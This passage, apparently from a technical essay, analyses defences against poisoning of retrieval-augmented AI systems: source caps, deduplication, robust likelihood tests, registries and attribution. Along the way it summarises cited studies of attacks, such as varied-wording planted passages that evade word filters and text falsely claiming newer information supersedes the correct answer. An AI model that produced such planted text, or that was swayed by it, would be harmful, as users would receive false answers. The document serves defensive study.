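where λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. This removes verbatim copies efficiently, but it can favour an attacker. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the system has already chosen a passage about Everest. A second honest passage matches the question at 0.9 but is very similar to the first, at 0.95, so it scores 0.345. A false passage about Mount Fuji matches at 0.8 with a similarity of 0.6 and scores 0.38, so the system picks it. Rules based on the wording of passages tend to discard honest agreement first, whereas rules based on ownership don't have this problem.

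There is little evidence on how well such rules work against planted texts. Many attack studies couldn't have tested a limit per website, because the standard collections for Natural Questions and HotpotQA come entirely from Wikipedia. The closest tests compare copies with differently worded texts. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) used sets of ten passages, of which six were planted, two supported the right answer and two were others. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the attacker's answer 4.0 percent of the time when the planted passages were near-identical and 22.8 percent when their wording varied. A filter that compares words caught all the near-identical sets and none of the varied ones.

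A filter that compares embeddings did better. At one setting, it flagged 86 percent of the varied sets and only 1.8 percent of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. However, ten honest passages form 45 pairs, so they would produce about 0.8 false matches on average.

Models don't reliably discount repetition themselves. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models discount exact repetition to some extent. But in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that 13 open models preferred a government source to a social media user, then switched to the user's claim when it appeared twice. It made little difference whether the second copy came from a new user or the same one. When the researchers showed the claim once and listed both users beside it, the models kept their original preference. An operator could easily do the same with reprints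 by showing the text once and naming every publisher.

Metales and colleagues tested a similar remedy in a system that selects which news claims to learn. They inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed a language model only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. With Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of false claims accepted fell from about 60 percent to 9 percent for verbatim copies, 14 percent for rewrites and 34 percent for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2, a smaller model, had similar reductions in false claims accepted, but its share of true claims accepted fell by 10 percentage points.

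Requiring two separate groups of reports worked much worse in a related simulation. The detector missed 8 percent of copies, so an attacker who published ten had a 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57 percent chance that at least one would count as a second source. The rule accepted the same share of copied lies, and it accepted every lie that two outlets had agreed on and written up separately. Phi-4 accepted 60 percent of those separately written lies whether or not the system removed copies, because there were none to remove.

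## When the single source is right

A cap that stops one hostile page from determining an answer also stops one correct page from doing so. This is the main objection to caps, because an answer should sometimes depend on one source. Four invented cases show how the problem varies.

If an appeal court reverses a ruling, a system searching an hour later might retrieve the court's notice and nine older pages that describe the ruling as good law. With equal votes, the outdated answer wins 9–1. The reversal made all nine pages wrong at once, so their agreement provides little more evidence than one page would.

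A manufacturer recalls a pram because its brake can fail. When a parent asks whether the pram is safe, the system retrieves the recall notice and nine favourable reviews. The notice should outweigh the reviews, even though a vote among the sources would favour them nine to one. The manufacturer knows about failures that no reviewer saw and has little reason to invent a defect in its own product. The reviews may not even conflict with the notice, because the brake could have worked during each test.

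A minor poet's birthplace might appear in only one parish history. A rule that requires two supporting pages would reject the correct answer. Without that rule, a system that only counts pages would accept it, but would also accept Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, another lone page in a data void.

An engineer might leak a memo showing that a company knew about a chemical spill it denies, while nine news sites carry the denial. If all nine rely on one press release, counting origins instead of pages changes the vote from 9–1 to 1–1. This is fairer, but the tie doesn't show which claim is true, and the model's source preferences may then favour the company. Schuster and colleagues found that 11 of 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals. They warn that special interests can capture institutions, and that an individual can be more credible than the official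 view.

### Why text alone can't settle it

No system that relies only on the retrieved text can get all such cases right. The argument has three premises:

1. An attacker can make a hostile page look like any honest page.
2. The system has no evidence apart from the text of the pages.
3. The false pages may outnumber the true ones.

Suppose one page reports that a court has reversed a ruling and nine describe the ruling as valid. The lone page could be true and the other nine false, or the lone page could be a forgery. By the first premise, the ten texts can be identical in both situations. By the second, the system has nothing else to go on, so it must answer "reversed" with the same probability q in both. The third premise means that it can't rule out either situation. Its chances of being right therefore satisfy

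P(correct if reversed) + P(correct if not reversed) ≤ q + (1 − q) = 1

When two situations give a system the same input but have different correct answers, a system that is right 95 percent of the time in one can be right at most 5 percent of the time in the other. A better language model would not change this limit.

The first premise is realistic for short factual claims. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), which presents two retrieval-stage defences, gives the example of two documents, one placing Mount Everest between Nepal and Tibet and the other placing it in Spain. Both match a question about Everest's location, so the defences may fail to remove the false one.

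Voting methods depend on the third premise being false. Xiang and colleagues assume that useful honest passages outnumber hostile ones, and argue that otherwise even a human couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone. Shen and colleagues also say that no defence can be both accurate and robust unless corruption is limited. In the court case, however, a limit on hostile pages isn't enough, because the nine outdated pages win the vote even though none of them is hostile. The system would need a limit on false pages, but just after a reversal nearly every page on the subject is false.

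### Evidence from outside the text

Signatures, registries, dates and the model's own knowledge can each weaken one of the first two premises.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. It weakens the first premise, because a forger could copy the style of a court notice but couldn't produce the court's signature without stealing its key. The signature shows who issued a text, not whether it is true or current. The court's signature on the original ruling would still be valid after the reversal. Signatures are least useful for the leaked memo, whose author may need to stay anonymous.

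An official registry, such as a court's list of decisions or a database of recalls, weakens the second premise. Such a registry can still leave things out, and models handle omissions badly. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to check answers that cited internet technical standards. Each model received the titles, dates and abstracts of an old standard and its replacement. When the record correctly listed the replacement, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each model caught.

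| Model | With the documents alone | With the faulty record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models had enough information to catch many of these errors but followed the record instead. With a warning that the record was incomplete, all the models except Gemma caught most of the errors they had missed because of the record, but the warning also brought back false alarms about standards that were still in force. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly found that models were especially likely to follow a false claim when it was presented as the official result of a lookup tool.

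Legal registries have gaps too. Lawyers use services called citators to check whether later cases have weakened or overturned a ruling. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) describes a study by Paul Hellyer of 357 citations that at least one of three major citators had marked as negative. All three agreed on only 53. Language models might help fill such gaps, but Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, found that the most accurate of four models from 2025 recognised only 21 of 30 citations that showed an earlier ruling was no longer valid, even though the models had received the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case.

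Dates also weaken the second premise, but an attacker can put any date on a page, and an honest new page may repeat old information. Even without an attacker, favouring recent pages can push current information out of the top results. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a search engine for current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. Ranking recent versions higher reduced the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five from 88 to 50 percent, but it also reduced the share with a current document from 87 to 70 percent.

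Models need the date a document stopped applying, which is different from the date it was written. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules. For 50 of them, they showed models the old document and changed only the date of the question, from before the reversal to after it. This had little effect on the answers. When they also gave the date the old guidance expired, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 to 50, depending on the format.

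An operator could use a registry to add expiry statements to old pages. The statements must come from a channel that attackers can't write to, because CorruptRAG's planted text succeeds by similarly claiming that newer information has replaced the correct answer.

A model can use its own knowledge to recognize a false page about a familiar subject, but that knowledge is weakest on new facts. Ahmed and colleagues found that all 12 models they tested were nearly perfect on medical reversals from years before their training. On recent reversals, GPT-4o was right 76 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 87 percent. No model can have learned about this morning's ruling in training, and few are likely to know where a minor poet was born.

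### The cost of a cap, in odds

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that, before the system reads the court's notice, the odds of a reversal are 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance. The notice is 20 times as likely to appear if the court has reversed the ruling as it is otherwise, so it should multiply the odds by 20:

- **without a cap:** 1/4 × 20 = 5, or odds of 5 to 1 (83 percent)
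- **with a cap of 3:** 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or odds of 3 to 4 (43 percent)

The cap keeps the system from accepting a claim even when the evidence justifies it. A second independent source with the same cap would raise the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69 percent. The cap therefore delays acceptance until another source confirms the claim. Confirmation might take an hour for a court ruling, but it may never come for the poet's birthplace.

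The statistician Peter Huber proposed this kind of cap in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965), limiting the factor that any one observation could contribute so that a few bad observations couldn't override the rest. Huber also recognised the drawback that the discordant minority might be a prime source of information for improving the theory.

The best cap depends on how often such sources are hostile. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, set out Huber's equations for choosing it. For a source that either reports a reversal or doesn't, the equation for the upper cap simplifies to

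best cap = (1 − ε) × P(report if true) / [ (1 − ε) × P(report if false) + ε ]

Here ε is the share of such sources that are hostile, and the two probabilities describe honest sources. The formula assumes the worst case, in which hostile sources report every reversal that didn't happen and none that did. The factor of 20 comes from supposing that honest sources report 80 percent of real reversals and report a false one in 4 percent of cases where nothing has changed.

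| Share of such sources that are hostile | Best cap | Odds after the report, starting from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| 1% | 16 | 4 to 1 |
| 5% | 8.6 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 0.7 to 1 |

A cap of 3 is right for a kind of source that is hostile about 18 percent of the time, but much too strict for one that is hostile 1 percent of the time. If a source is hostile about 43 percent of the time, the best cap falls to 1 and its report is worthless. Saha and Ramdas also consider a broader form of corruption, under which no useful test would exist in this example once the corrupted share reached 38 percent.

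The harm of each kind of error determines how high the odds must be before the system should accept the claim:

accept if odds > (harm of accepting a false claim) / (harm of rejecting a true one)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the odds must exceed 1 to 1, so in this example the system should accept the lone report as long as fewer than 14 percent of such sources are hostile. That limit falls to 2.6 percent if accepting a false claim is three times as harmful as rejecting a true one, and rises to 36 percent if the reverse holds.

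A recall notice belongs in the last group, because ignoring a real one could injure a child, while a false one mainly costs the manufacturer sales. A page that gives a new support number for a bank needs the opposite treatment. But the hostile share of recall notices could increase if an operator relaxes the cap for anything that looks like one, because rivals will have more reason to forge them. The operator should therefore relax it only for notices with evidence that is hard to fake, such as publication on the manufacturer's own website or in an official database.

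### Evidence on the cost

Systems without a cap already have trouble when one current page competes with outdated ones. Ouyang and colleagues gave models three passages for each question, one of them current, and told the models to prefer the most recent information. When the other two passages were irrelevant, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered 93 percent of questions correctly and gave a wrong or misleading answer to 4 percent. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, correct answers fell to 81 percent and wrong or misleading answers rose to 14 percent. The same change lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 77 to 54 percent. These models date from 2024, but the test used only one outdated passage per question, whereas the court's notice competes with nine.

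Ahmed and colleagues found that open models followed a single up-to-date document in 97 to 100 percent of trials, but also that a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had given correctly without retrieval. A cap strict enough to prevent those errors would also block many of the corrections from up-to-date documents, unless the system had outside evidence of which document was current.

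A model can also leave out a correct answer that only one document supports, even when all the retrieved documents are accurate. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) studied questions with several right answers, such as the birth year of Michael Jordan, which is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name. They gave a model one document for one answer and one to three for the other. As the imbalance grew, ordinary RAG's score fell by up to 8 percent because the model increasingly left out the answer with less support.

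Defences that keep only one consistent group of passages can make this worse. On another set of questions with several right answers, GPT-4o-mini with ordinary RAG listed all the right answers and no wrong ones 51.5 percent of the time. With Astute RAG, which sorts passages into consistent groups and answers from the most reliable group, it did so 15 percent of the time. Two larger open models had much smaller losses, of 1 and 7 percentage points. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes another defence, GRADA, which raises the rank of documents that resemble many others and lowers the rank of isolated ones. GRADA would probably lower the rank of the court's notice for the same reason it lowers that of a lone hostile page.

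Questions that combine facts from several documents pose a related problem, because each document may be the only source for its part of the answer. Keyword voting lost the most accuracy on these questions because the model read each passage separately. A cap that let the model combine passages first might reduce accuracy less.

### Alternatives to silent outvoting

A system could attribute a lone source's claim instead of simply accepting or ignoring it. For example, it could write, "According to a notice on the appeal court's website, the court reversed this ruling today. Older pages still describe it as valid." A reader could then check the notice. Attribution suits the leaked memo particularly well because the system can report that the memo exists without vouching for it.

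Descriptions of a source can change how models treat its claims. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that models followed a source more often when told it had a better record of accuracy. When Shah and colleagues relabelled their faulty record as an unverified note from an automated tagger, the same three models again caught most of what the record had made them miss. Because an attacker can also add flattering descriptions, the operator has to supply the labels. These experiments didn't test how labels affect people. Naming the source may do little for a reader who never clicks on it, and AI answers sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims.

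Showing the disagreement goes further, because the reader sees each answer and the evidence for it. Wang and colleagues built a system called MADAM-RAG to do this. A separate copy of the model answers from each document, then reads a summary of all the answers and may revise its own, for up to three rounds. A final step combines the remaining answers. On questions with several right answers, MADAM-RAG raised the share of fully correct responses from 54 to 58 percent with a Llama model, 41 to 53 percent with a Qwen model and 51.5 to 63 percent with GPT-4o-mini.

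The method did much worse on a mixed set that included false or irrelevant documents. It was fully correct only 26 to 34 percent of the time, though still slightly better than ordinary RAG. Showing disagreement also guarantees an attacker some benefit, because the answer now shows every reader a hostile page's claim that would previously have been outvoted. That may be acceptable for a disputed historical date, but a scam support number could do harm just by appearing in the answer.

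Declining to answer avoids this, but models seldom do it unprompted. Schuster and colleagues showed 13 models two contradictory tables, with nothing to indicate which was right, and offered "Can't be answered" as an option. Only one model gave that option an average probability above 50 percent, and eight gave it less than 10 percent. Ouyang and colleagues found that models were appropriately uncertain when the search returned nothing useful, but often gave confident wrong answers when it returned only outdated passages.

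Refusal is clearly the best response when the model's memory is outdated and the retrieved text is false, a situation that *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025) includes in its benchmark. But if the system refused whenever a source contradicted its memory, anyone who could plant one contradictory page could block a correct answer. Refusal would also serve the parent with the pram poorly, because they need to hear about the recall even if the system can't confirm it.

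Searching again can resolve some of these cases if the new search covers different sources. For the court ruling, the system should check the court's own records, since another web search would probably return more of the same outdated pages. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* recommends wider retrieval and a consistency check for time-sensitive questions, but consistency is misleading when the sources share an error, as the nine outdated pages do.

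Asking several models to confirm an answer from the same documents doesn't provide independent evidence. In *TriShieldRAG*, models from three companies answered from a shared set of retrieved documents. Their agreement reached 96 percent in tests where nearly 99 percent of attacks succeeded. According to the study, a second search helps only if the system has a sound way to decide which documents to discard. Otherwise, it may discard the one correct page and keep the false ones.

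Where errors could do serious harm, an operator can set stricter limits on which sources the system may use. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for lawyers who represent people who can't afford one. Its designers considered letting it search all state and federal case law, but decided this would be too unreliable without information on which cases were still valid. They cited an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8 percent of lower-court decisions. The tool instead searches past legal briefs, internal documents and public directives, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases. This makes the tool more reliable but narrower, and it can still return an overturned ruling until someone updates the alerts.
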